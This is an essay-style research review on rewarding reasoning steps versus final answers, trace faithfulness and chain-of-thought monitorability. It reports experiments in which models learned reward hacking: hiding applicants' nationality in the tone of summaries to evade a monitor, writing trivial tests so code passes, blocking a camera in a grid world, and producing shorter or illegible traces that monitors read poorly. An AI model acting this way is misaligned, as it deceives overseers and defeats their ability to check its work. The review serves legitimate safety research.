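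Final outcomes reveal the value of individual steps only if the same situations recur across many different traces. For a language model, the situation includes everything written so far, so two traces that begin differently never reach the same situation, and C can grow exponentially with length. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies a case with this exponential growth, in which the information that a final result carries about an earlier step shrinks by a constant factor with each step in between. In one example, a semiconductor wafer goes through 50 stages, each preserving 85% of the signal, and the factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. These tests reveal the quality of the work only in about the last 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. Testing ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages. Having a model make many attempts at the same question,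 as GRPO does, also helps little if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, any number of attempts gives at most as much information as ten independent ones. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise identifies tasks that an algorithm can learn efficiently from step rewards but not from outcomes alone.

Emadi's analysis is the best defence of the learning argument, because it applies to long problems, where correct training steps also mattered most in the experiments. But it describes a limit on what a model can learn about which early steps were good, and a model may improve without learning that. R1-Zero made large gains on competition problems with rewards for final answers and format alone, possibly because avoiding an early mistake matters less when the model can notice and repair it.

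Since 2023, developers have had most trouble with the third premise, that step labels are accurate and hard to exploit. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also considered reward hacking inevitable, meaning that the model would learn to raise its score without reasoning any better. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example of reward hacking, but it involves a reward model for helpfulness, so it is only indirect evidence about step scores. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models generalize poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language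 models that critique each step.

Even a careful checker can blame the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a mistake may look reasonable given everything before it and become apparent only when later steps build on it. They prove that no checker limited to what precedes each step can always find the earliest sign of an error.

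Researchers still use step scores, but they now try to limit how much depends on them. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes the scores are useful and looks for a way to add them to GRPO without losing the reliability of answer checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with checks that a program derives from each operation's declared input and output types. A model can't pass these checks just by sounding convincing, but they cover only what the declared types express.

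### Trusting answers that nobody can check

A checked derivation can also justify trust in an answer that nobody can check directly:

1. If the starting assumptions are true and every step is correct, the conclusion is true.
2. A person or program can judge each step without already knowing the answer.
3. The model can write derivations that pass this check on the questions people care about.

Therefore, people can rely on the model's answers to those questions even when they have no other way to test them.

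People already trust much engineering on these grounds. The research organization Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope in *The spectrum*, part of its 2022 post "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they hadn't seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way on long-range forecasts and policy questions, where results arrive decades later or never.

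The derivation can justify the answer even if the model found the answer another way. Suppose someone notices that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1, 4 and 9, and guesses that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². She then finds a proof. The claim holds for n = 1. If it holds for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it holds for n + 1 as well. She believed the theorem before she had a proof, but the proof gives everyone else sufficient reason to believe it. Similarly, a model that settled on its answer before writing anything could still write a derivation that gives readers sufficient reason to believe the answer.

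The wrong-step experiments therefore do not undermine the logic of this argument. They show that a right answer is poor evidence of a valid trace, so someone has to check the steps. The preference of Kambhampati and colleagues for checking solutions does not count against the argument where the derivation is the solution, as when someone asks for a proof. The people in the trust study were swayed by traces they could not verify, which is a good reason to have someone else verify them.

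Outside mathematics, it can matter that a model chose its answer before writing its reasoning. Ought gives the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements by searching for studies, keeping the sound trials on similar people, and summarizing what remains. A model that had already guessed "yes" could cite three good trials in favour and leave out four against, and every sentence in its trace would still be true. To catch this, a checker would have to repeat the search and check which trials the model chose as well as what it wrote about them.

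The second premise, that someone can judge the steps without knowing the answer, has been tested less than the success in mathematics suggests. Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers to the main phase of their project if they agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The labellers also saw the correct final answer to each problem as they worked, and nobody could give them that answer in the cases where people most want assurance.

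Small error rates also compound. Emadi points out that if each step in a chain of 100 has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of being correct. A reward equal to the proportion of correct steps would still average 0.99, so training could settle on traces in which nearly every step is correct but the whole is seldom valid.

Formal proof checkers can label steps without relying on known answers or on people, who get tired. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language. This model can make mistakes, so its judgment is weaker evidence than full verification in Lean. But it can be used on proofs that haven't been translated into Lean, which is most proofs.

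### Removing the reward for unwanted means

The argument from safety concerns the incentives that training creates:

1. If training rewards measured results, a capable enough model will learn to get them by unwanted means whenever that is easier.
2. If training instead rewards each step because people endorse it, unwanted means bring no extra reward.
3. The steps that people judge are what determines the result.

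Therefore, process supervision removes the incentive to reach results by unwanted means.

Ought mentions tampering with sensors and corrupting institutions as unwanted means, and calls its alternative "safety by construction". It had in mind systems with separate parts, where one network might write search queries, another pick out relevant passages and a third summarize them, each trained on human examples of its own task. Ought contrasts this with MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess. One part of MuZero looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training adjusts all the parts together to win games, so that part need not represent anything a person would recognize. Lightman and colleagues applied the argument to single reasoning traces. They called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and reported that it also improved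 accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show in *MONA* that rewarding steps is not enough to make the second premise true. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose step i to maximize its own reward plus all later ones, rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T. Training can therefore favor a step that people find merely acceptable if it sets up a large reward later. The process-supervised form of GRPO also credits each step with later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximizes only rᵢ + aᵢ, where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the step leads to.

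In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". The monitor hardly ever objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. Under MONA, with the same rewards, the model scored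 about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA led to a lower measured score but better code. The last experiment used a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary reinforcement learning produced this cheating 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect one. These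 training runs were very short, so longer ones might close some of the gap.

The overseer's approval also must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its success as the approval score, the model in training went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. This rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's, which depend on final answers. Such labels may help a model learn, but they bring back the incentive that the safety argument is meant to remove. However, a model trained with independent approval will not discover good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for today's.

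None of this applies directly to the individual lines of a trace. Farquhar and colleagues treat a turn of dialogue as a natural step, so a trace and its answer would usually form one step, and MONA does not prevent cheating within a step. In the loan experiment, the model had only the rewritten application when it made its decision, so that text determined the result. A model writing a trace can still see the question and, like the models trained on swapped traces, may work out the answer within its layers. It could then write steps that a supervisor approves line by line while getting its answer by a method the supervisor never sees.

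The wrong-step experiments undermine this argument's premise that the judged steps determine the result. Dividing the work among separate model calls, each of which sees only the previous call's output, would partly restore that premise. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt a model's messages to outside tools from their objection because those messages have to mean something outside the model.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reply for single traces. A transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential calculation in one pass through its layers, so a long enough calculation has to use the trace as working memory. On sufficiently hard tasks, the trace must therefore contain information that the model uses. Swapped-trace models did poorly on longer school problems, which fits this explanation.

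The reply establishes only part of what the safety argument needs. A model could use its working memory in a code that nobody can read, and the objectionable part of its reasoning might be short enough to fit within the model's layers without being written out. Korbak and colleagues also accept that some harmful actions take little reasoning, and that training the steps directly may make them a less faithful record of how the model decides. They still think developers might reasonably accept process supervision if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and only slightly reduced monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what the model is doing.

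## Whether written steps become correct and stay correct

If a model rewarded only for right answers learned to write correct steps anyway, developers would have little reason to judge the steps. It seems plausible that a model would learn this, because a wrong step in a long calculation usually ruins the answer. The experiments that trained models on wrong steps don't show whether this happens, since they mostly used traces fixed in advance, whereas a model in reinforcement learning writes its own.

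### What rewarding answers does to the steps

Uesato and colleagues measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two main ways. One version imitated solutions written by people. The other started from five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, learned from those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model for major mistakes. The table gives percentages, and its last column counts only solutions with right answers.

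| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Answer rewards | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
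| Rewards from an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Answer rewards produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, but more of those answers followed a wrong step. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. With answer rewards, 19.8% of right answers followed a wrong step, but that figure falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. For imitation, the figure ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% under the same two rules. When Uesato and colleagues added answer rewards after imitation, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of right answers that followed a wrong step stayed about level, at 12.1%.

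The 5.5% in the last row is surprising, because the outcome reward model had learned only from whether solutions ended in the right answer. Its predictions at individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Answer labels can therefore teach sound steps if they are first used to train a reward model that tracks whether steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case, since wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, a bad step such as manipulating a user may be what produces a good result.

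In the maze experiments, a program could check every step exactly. After training models on correct A* logs, Valmeekam and colleagues trained them further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes. The table tracks each model's results on the kind of maze it was trained on. The "both" rows, calculated from the other two, give the percentage of all test mazes with both a legal path and a valid trace.

| | Before GRPO | Halfway | End |
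|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style model: legal path | 56.2 | 82.4 | 89.1 |
| Valid trace, among legal paths | 81.1 | 65.3 | 43.4 |
| Both | 45.6 | 53.8 | 38.7 |
| Wilson model: legal path | 79.9 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| Valid trace, among legal paths | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Both | 77.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 |

The Searchformer-style model ended up far more accurate, but fewer than half of its right answers followed a valid trace. That share could have fallen partly because the model wrote poor traces for newly solved mazes. But the share of mazes with both a legal path and a valid trace also fell by 15 points in the second half of training, so the model must have stopped writing valid traces for some mazes where it previously had. The traces also became better formed but worse as searches. Across all five types of test maze, malformed text fell from 31% of responses to 22%, while the share whose first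 error was exploring a cell that had never been on the list rose from 18% to 40%.

GRPO didn't repair traces that started out irrelevant, either. It raised the accuracy of the Wilson model trained on swapped traces from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the model produced no valid traces. In models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces, the share of right answers with valid traces rose from 84.9% to 91.9% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, but fell from 81.2% to 73.6% when half were swapped and from 30.3% to 13.2% when three quarters were. The model with three quarters swapped had the largest gain in accuracy, from 60.0% to 91.2%.

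### An argument that answer rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a proof that GRPO should make correct reasoning more common, even when the reward depends only on the answer. By correct reasoning they mean a trace that is both accurate and complete. Let p be the share of attempts with such a trace, α the chance that one of them ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for all other traces. The proof assumes that α is greater than β. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO scores are then

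- correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises throughout training.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question. Four contain correct reasoning, and three of those four reach the right answer. Of the other twelve, three also reach it. GRPO gives each of the six successes a score of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Correct reasoning therefore averages +0.77 and incorrect reasoning −0.26, in line with the theorem. But the three successes with incorrect reasoning get the same +1.29 as the three with correct reasoning, so the reward discourages incorrect reasoning only because it fails more often.

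Searchformer-style mazes easily meet the assumption. Before GRPO, nearly every valid trace led to a legal path, compared with about a fifth of invalid traces (β). Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as the model stops reaching right answers by luck. Instead, it rose to about four fifths, because the model became much better at finding paths that its trace did not support. Valid traces also became rarer overall, contrary to the theorem's conclusion. One likely reason is that the proof assumes training can adjust valid and invalid traces separately. In a real model they share the same weights, so reinforcing a successful invalid trace on one maze can change what the model writes on the next. Wen and colleagues allow for exceptions, in which training strengthens biases that happen to produce right answers.

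Wen and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics are more encouraging. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training that rewarded correct answers. In a common test, a model gets a set number of attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt has the right answer. With enough attempts, the original model catches up on this test, which has led some researchers to argue that the training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

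They also repeated the training to track how the reasoning changed. Among right answers, the share with correct reasoning began to rise within the first few training steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard questions, but the rise was slow. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly on almost every attempt, yet a substantial fraction of those attempts still contained flawed reasoning.

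These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a version of DeepSeek-R1. It checked each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results for traces that passed at least once, in a majority of checks, or every time. If the judge missed a given flaw at random 20% of the time, a flawed trace would pass all three checks less than 1% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the judge tends to miss the same flaw each time. Wen and colleagues also read some of the hardest cases, concentrating on right answers that the untrained model had reached by bad reasoning. In one of these, the model treated a rhombus as a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer of 480. Such cases are evidence that the judge was right to reject traces. They are weaker evidence that it was right to accept the trained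 model's traces, which the comparison also depends on.

If the judge is broadly reliable, correct reasoning became more common among right answers even though a right answer earns the same reward whether or not its reasoning is correct. A plausible explanation is that training covers thousands of questions, and a sound method will often help with the next problem, while mistaking a rhombus for a square may work once but won't help again. Competition problems probably offer few general ways to reach the answer without correct reasoning. A maze model can evidently learn one, since the swapped models find paths while writing about a different maze.

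Experiments with exact checks on chess traces gave a less favourable result. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 traces, each of which covers three candidate moves, gives the chance of winning after each, and ends with a choice. A program could check these claims against Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Rewarding only the format and the chosen move raised Qwen3-8B's move accuracy from 21.2% to 53.4%, but the average error in its stated winning chances grew by almost half. The share of positions in which the model chose the move its own trace rated highest fell from 96.1% to 72.1%. When Kim and colleagues also rewarded correct claims, that share was 97.8% and move accuracy was 53.6%, so the gain in accuracy did not require the model to depart from its own ratings more often.

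Kim and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K, where answer rewards improved the answers but worsened the arithmetic and consistency of the steps. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports a more positive result on the same problems. A language model judge found fewer errors in the steps after training with answer rewards, particularly on problems the model had newly learned to solve. The paper calls this an improvement in local coherence and warns against treating it as validity, since steps can fit together without being correct for the problem. Different starting points may explain some of the disagreement, because Kim and colleagues first teach a model to write regular, checkable traces, which leaves the steps more room to get worse.

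Results across a wider range of tasks are just as mixed. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards on 40 tasks and measured the sufficiency of its traces. An insufficient trace can't be a complete derivation, so falling sufficiency suggests that validity may be falling too. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, the model began to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross. On matrix problems, its accuracy could improve while its traces shrank to outlines with no intermediate results. Tasks that began with sufficient traces tended to keep them, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between sufficiency before and after training. Fine-tuning on a small set of good traces beforehand raised sufficiency considerably, and it kept rising during reinforcement learning.

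Rewarding correct answers mostly removes the errors that lead to wrong answers. It improves the written steps when a problem is hard to solve without correct steps and the model already writes some correct steps. When the model can reach the answer another way, the steps can get worse while accuracy rises.

### Whether valid steps survive harder problems

Training on valid traces avoids that difficulty at the start, since every step in the training data is correct. Puduppully and colleagues trained their iGSM model this way on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. The table gives the results as percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

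| Operations | Right answers | Valid traces among right answers | Valid traces among all answers | Right answers among invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 40.8 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 92.5 | 80.2 | 31.6 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 70.9 | 33.3 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 78.6 | 56.7 | 33.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 | 31.8 |

The trace was invalid for 0.5% of right answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Very little of this increase comes from longer problems having more steps to get wrong. At a constant error rate per operation, a model with 98.8% valid traces at 15 operations would have about 98.2% at 23. It actually had 42.4%, so the error rate per operation must have risen steeply beyond the lengths the model had trained on. The chance that an invalid trace would still end in the right answer hardly changed between 20 and 23 operations, so right answers became a worse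 guide to the steps because valid traces became less common.

Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations, 366 had faults that a program could find from the trace alone. Nearly all of these broke the expected format, for instance by using a symbol the model had never defined. The other 384, or 51.2%, passed every check that can be done without looking at the problem. In almost all of them, a step used the wrong quantity, as in the manatee example. The checker found no arithmetic errors in invalid traces with right answers at any of the five levels, so rechecking only the arithmetic would have caught none of them.

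The wrong quantity usually had the right value by coincidence or was later multiplied by zero. Occasionally the mistake reached the end and cancelled out. In one problem about national parks, the model calculated the number of animals in Amboseli as 15 instead of 6. The Serengeti had 5 more zebra paddocks than Amboseli had animals, and its number of cheetah runs was 9 times the difference between those two numbers. The difference is 5 however many animals Amboseli has, so the model correctly answered 9 × 5 = 45, or 22 modulo 23.

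Such coincidences are much more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics because iGSM has only 23 possible values, so two quantities often match and zeros are common. The 31.6% is therefore not a good estimate for other subjects. The amount of deterioration also varies between experiments. The creators of iGSM reported that a model trained by the same recipe gave a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, whereas Puduppully and colleagues got 39.7%. Their second run was about ten points less accurate than their first, but the same share of its right answers, 68%, had valid traces. Doubling the training raised that share only to 71%.

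Mazes show a similar decline with length. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* logs ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, the model found a legal path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those paths followed a valid trace. On mazes with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2% and validity among right answers fell to 51.8%. Length alone would have lowered validity only to roughly 78%. On mazes easier than any in training, validity was 93.2%.

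Validity also depended on the type of maze, and it was not always higher on familiar types. The Searchformer-style model wrote valid traces for 81.1% of its right answers on the kind of maze it was trained on, its lowest figure for any kind, and for 93.0% on Kruskal mazes, which it had never seen in training. Pretraining helped a great deal, but within limits. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on correct A* logs from Wilson mazes, wrote a valid trace for every right answer on all three kinds of maze without loops, including the two that were new to it. On Drunkard's Walk caves, only 33.7% of its legal paths came after a valid trace, and a user who had seen only the first three kinds would have had no warning of this drop.

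Steps can also stay true but become irrelevant. Every iGSM training problem asks for the last quantity in its chain, so a model could learn to work towards the end of the chain without using the question. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by keeping a problem's text and asking about a different quantity. In the salt-marsh problem, asking for the salivary glands in each manatee makes the last two steps unnecessary. On problems generated with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of right answers that included unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant facts from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities belonged to the chain for the original question. The apparently careful selection of relevant steps was partly a habit learned from the way the problems were posed.

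When training rewards steps directly, the improvement only partly carries over to tasks unlike those used in training. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards steps that the required evidence supports and discourages unsupported ones, even when they lead to the right answer. This raised the proportion of supported steps by 31.1% on the kind of task used in training, but by only 6.5% out of distribution.

### What a reader can infer from a right answer

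How much a right answer reveals about the steps depends on the same three quantities as the theorem about GRPO. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a right answer has a valid trace is

pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

where p is the share of valid traces among all answers, and α and β are the chances of a right answer after a valid and an invalid trace. For iGSM problems with 23 operations, p is 0.42, α is 0.94 and β is 0.32, which gives 0.68. A right answer is still useful evidence there, since it raises the chance of a valid trace from 42% to 68%. At 15 operations it adds almost nothing, because nearly every trace is valid to begin with.

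The answer format affects β. On a question with four options, a model that guesses after an invalid trace will pick the right option at least a quarter of the time. If a fifth of its traces were valid and these nearly always led to the right answer, a right answer would come with a valid trace only about half the time. Guessing rarely works when the answer is a number with thousands of possible values, but a model can still reach the right answer in other ways after an invalid trace. For instance, guessing is unlikely to explain the many invalid traces with right answers that Lee and Hockenmaier cite on olympiad-level problems.

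A model's overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. GRPO made the Searchformer-style maze model more accurate, but its correct answers were then about half as likely as before to come after a valid trace.

Steps that are valid when checked against the problem are better evidence of a right answer than a right answer is of valid steps. In iGSM at 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in the right answer, while only 68% of right answers had a valid trace. Most of the 6% of valid traces with wrong answers combined quantities incorrectly, an error the checker doesn't test for.

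## Whether written steps stay readable

Steps can be wrong and still easy to read, like the salt-marsh trace with the wrong 21. A person or program can find that mistake by comparing the trace with the problem, but not if the steps are unreadable or missing. Process supervision and monitoring therefore both need traces that stay legible and reasonably complete.

Text that makes no sense is a different problem from text that makes sense but leaves out what an overseer needs. Suppose a model answers the salt-marsh question after writing only "18, 21, 21, 16, 14". A reader who has the problem can work out what each number stands for and rebuild the five steps, so this trace is compressed but still usable. If the model writes nothing before its answer, the reader has no steps to check. The scrambled salt-marsh opening has plenty of text, but a reader can't follow it. Much of the early concern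 was about unreadable text, but the decline in monitorability that OpenAI measured in 2026 came mostly from traces that were shorter and omitted more.

### Why traces start out readable

A pretrained model has learned to continue text that people wrote, including textbooks and worked solutions, so it is by far most likely to write its traces in ordinary language. Fine-tuning usually strengthens this tendency because developers tend to choose examples that people can read, as DeepSeek did before the main reinforcement learning for R1.

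When GRPO rewards only right answers, a correct response gets the same score whether its reasoning is readable or garbled, so training makes both kinds of correct response more likely. Reasoning probably stays readable because the model starts out writing readable text and has learned most of its skills in it. A private shorthand would help only if the model could both write it and use it later, and training would have to produce both abilities together.

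OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a more optimistic reason to expect informative traces. Reinforcement learning favours text that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, and if nobody penalizes what the trace contains, the model has no incentive to leave useful reasoning out. But OpenAI also lists ways the same training could make traces less informative. Limits on length reward the model for writing less. The model may also learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-reward answers, even though nobody grades the reasoning itself. Random noise in training can also make the text drift.

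Even a small length penalty can have a large effect on training. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every 100 tokens, and a model answers a question correctly in all 16 attempts, eight of them 300 tokens long and eight 1,500. Without the penalty, every attempt would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the question. With it, the short attempts earn 0.97 and the long ones 0.85. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.91, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.06, so the short attempts score +1 and the long ones −1. On questions it has already mastered, the model therefore learns only to write less, and the scores that teach it this are the same as if half the attempts had been right and half wrong.

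### Mixed languages and illegible passages

The best-known early case of traces becoming harder to read is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a solution. Its base model had been trained on large amounts of both, and a correct answer received the same reward in either language. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the intended language. This made the language more consistent but slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people preferred reading the resulting traces. The drop is only weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, since training for any second reward can reduce accuracy. Mixed-language traces are also only mildly illegible, because a bilingual reader or another language model can follow them.

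Jose (2025) found more serious cases in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Many of the 14 reasoning models in the study, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then returned to readable prose for the final answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions, where an overseer would most want to see it.

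Jose then tested whether the model used the illegible text. Accuracy fell by 53% when the model had to answer using only the legible parts of its trace, which suggests that it had been using the illegible parts. However, legibility and accuracy were unrelated across repeated attempts at the same questions. Cutting passages also left the model with a broken text unlike anything it would normally write, and that alone could have lowered accuracy. The illegible passages may carry reasoning in a compressed or coded form, or they may be leftovers that training put no pressure on the model to remove.

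To track such changes, developers need a measure they can apply cheaply to many traces. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade a trace's legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Coverage is stricter than sufficiency, which tolerates missing steps. The trace "18, 21, 21, 16, 14" would probably score higher on legibility than on coverage.

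Emmons and colleagues first checked the grader on traces they had deliberately damaged, then applied it to several leading models on difficult benchmarks. The models scored highly on both properties. Jose's findings are compatible with these high scores if illegible passages occur mainly in certain models and on the hardest questions. The grader's scores may also be too high, because a strong language model can follow text and fill gaps that a human reader could not. Emmons and colleagues intended the scores to describe traces written under ordinary conditions, and they recommend separate tests for models that might try to mislead a monitor.

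### The clearest traces and the most useful ones

Even developers who choose their training traces carefully may have to trade readability against accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to judge four kinds of trace for the same set of questions about overlapping events. The four kinds were R1's own traces, summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), explanations of them by the same model, and the short, rule-based correct traces from the researchers' training experiments.

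Each person saw five examples of only one kind and rated statements about that kind from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average ratings. Higher ratings are better in the first three rows and worse in the last three.

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-based traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
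| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues then fine-tuned small models on each kind. R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-based traces, which people found clearest, gave the lowest. People found summaries of the R1 traces much easier to follow than the traces themselves, but models trained on the summaries were usually less accurate, so something the summaries leave out evidently helps a model learn.

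R1's traces may be better training material partly because they are far longer than the rule-based ones, which have about two sentences. Longer traces give a model more working to imitate and more tokens to compute over when it answers. The study therefore doesn't show that obscure writing is better training material than clear writing of the same length. R1's ratings were also slightly above the midpoint of the scale, which means people found its traces tiring more than incomprehensible. The task, looking up a fact in a passage, needs little reasoning, and people might find a long trace more helpful on a problem they could not solve at a glance.

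Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should separate the traces they train on from the explanations they show to users. That would suit a user who wants to understand an answer, but an overseer who reads only the explanation has to trust that it leaves out nothing important from the original trace.

### From stable traces to shorter ones

As recently as December 2025, the evidence from leading models was reassuring. OpenAI had built 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 environments, in which a second model reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about its behaviour. Some evaluations change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the question is whether the change influenced the first model's answer. Others use problems with few possible solution methods, and the question is which steps the first model took. The rest concern a measurable property of the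 result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it detects by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags every case catches all the cheating but scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work. The score depends on more than legibility, since a monitor can also fail when a clear trace never mentions the behavior it is checking for.

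OpenAI found that monitors did much better when they read the trace than when they read only actions and final answers, and that longer traces were easier to monitor. During two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Developers can't count on this early rise. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) looked for it across several model families and kinds of training problem, and found that it depends strongly on the training data and that the data's diversity is critical.

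OpenAI's study also found an early sign that larger models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that wrote more could match a larger one that wrote little, and the smaller one was easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The size of that tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them did not fit the trend.

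Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that a monitor that read only the trace did worse on Astra, OpenAI's newest model, than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Most of the difference came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra's traces were also empty or nearly empty more often. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in three environments: sabotage, coding tasks that cannot be done honestly, and health questions with missing evidence.

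Comparing traces of equal length helps to locate the cause but understates the practical loss, because users choose a model's effort level and the length of the trace follows from that. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

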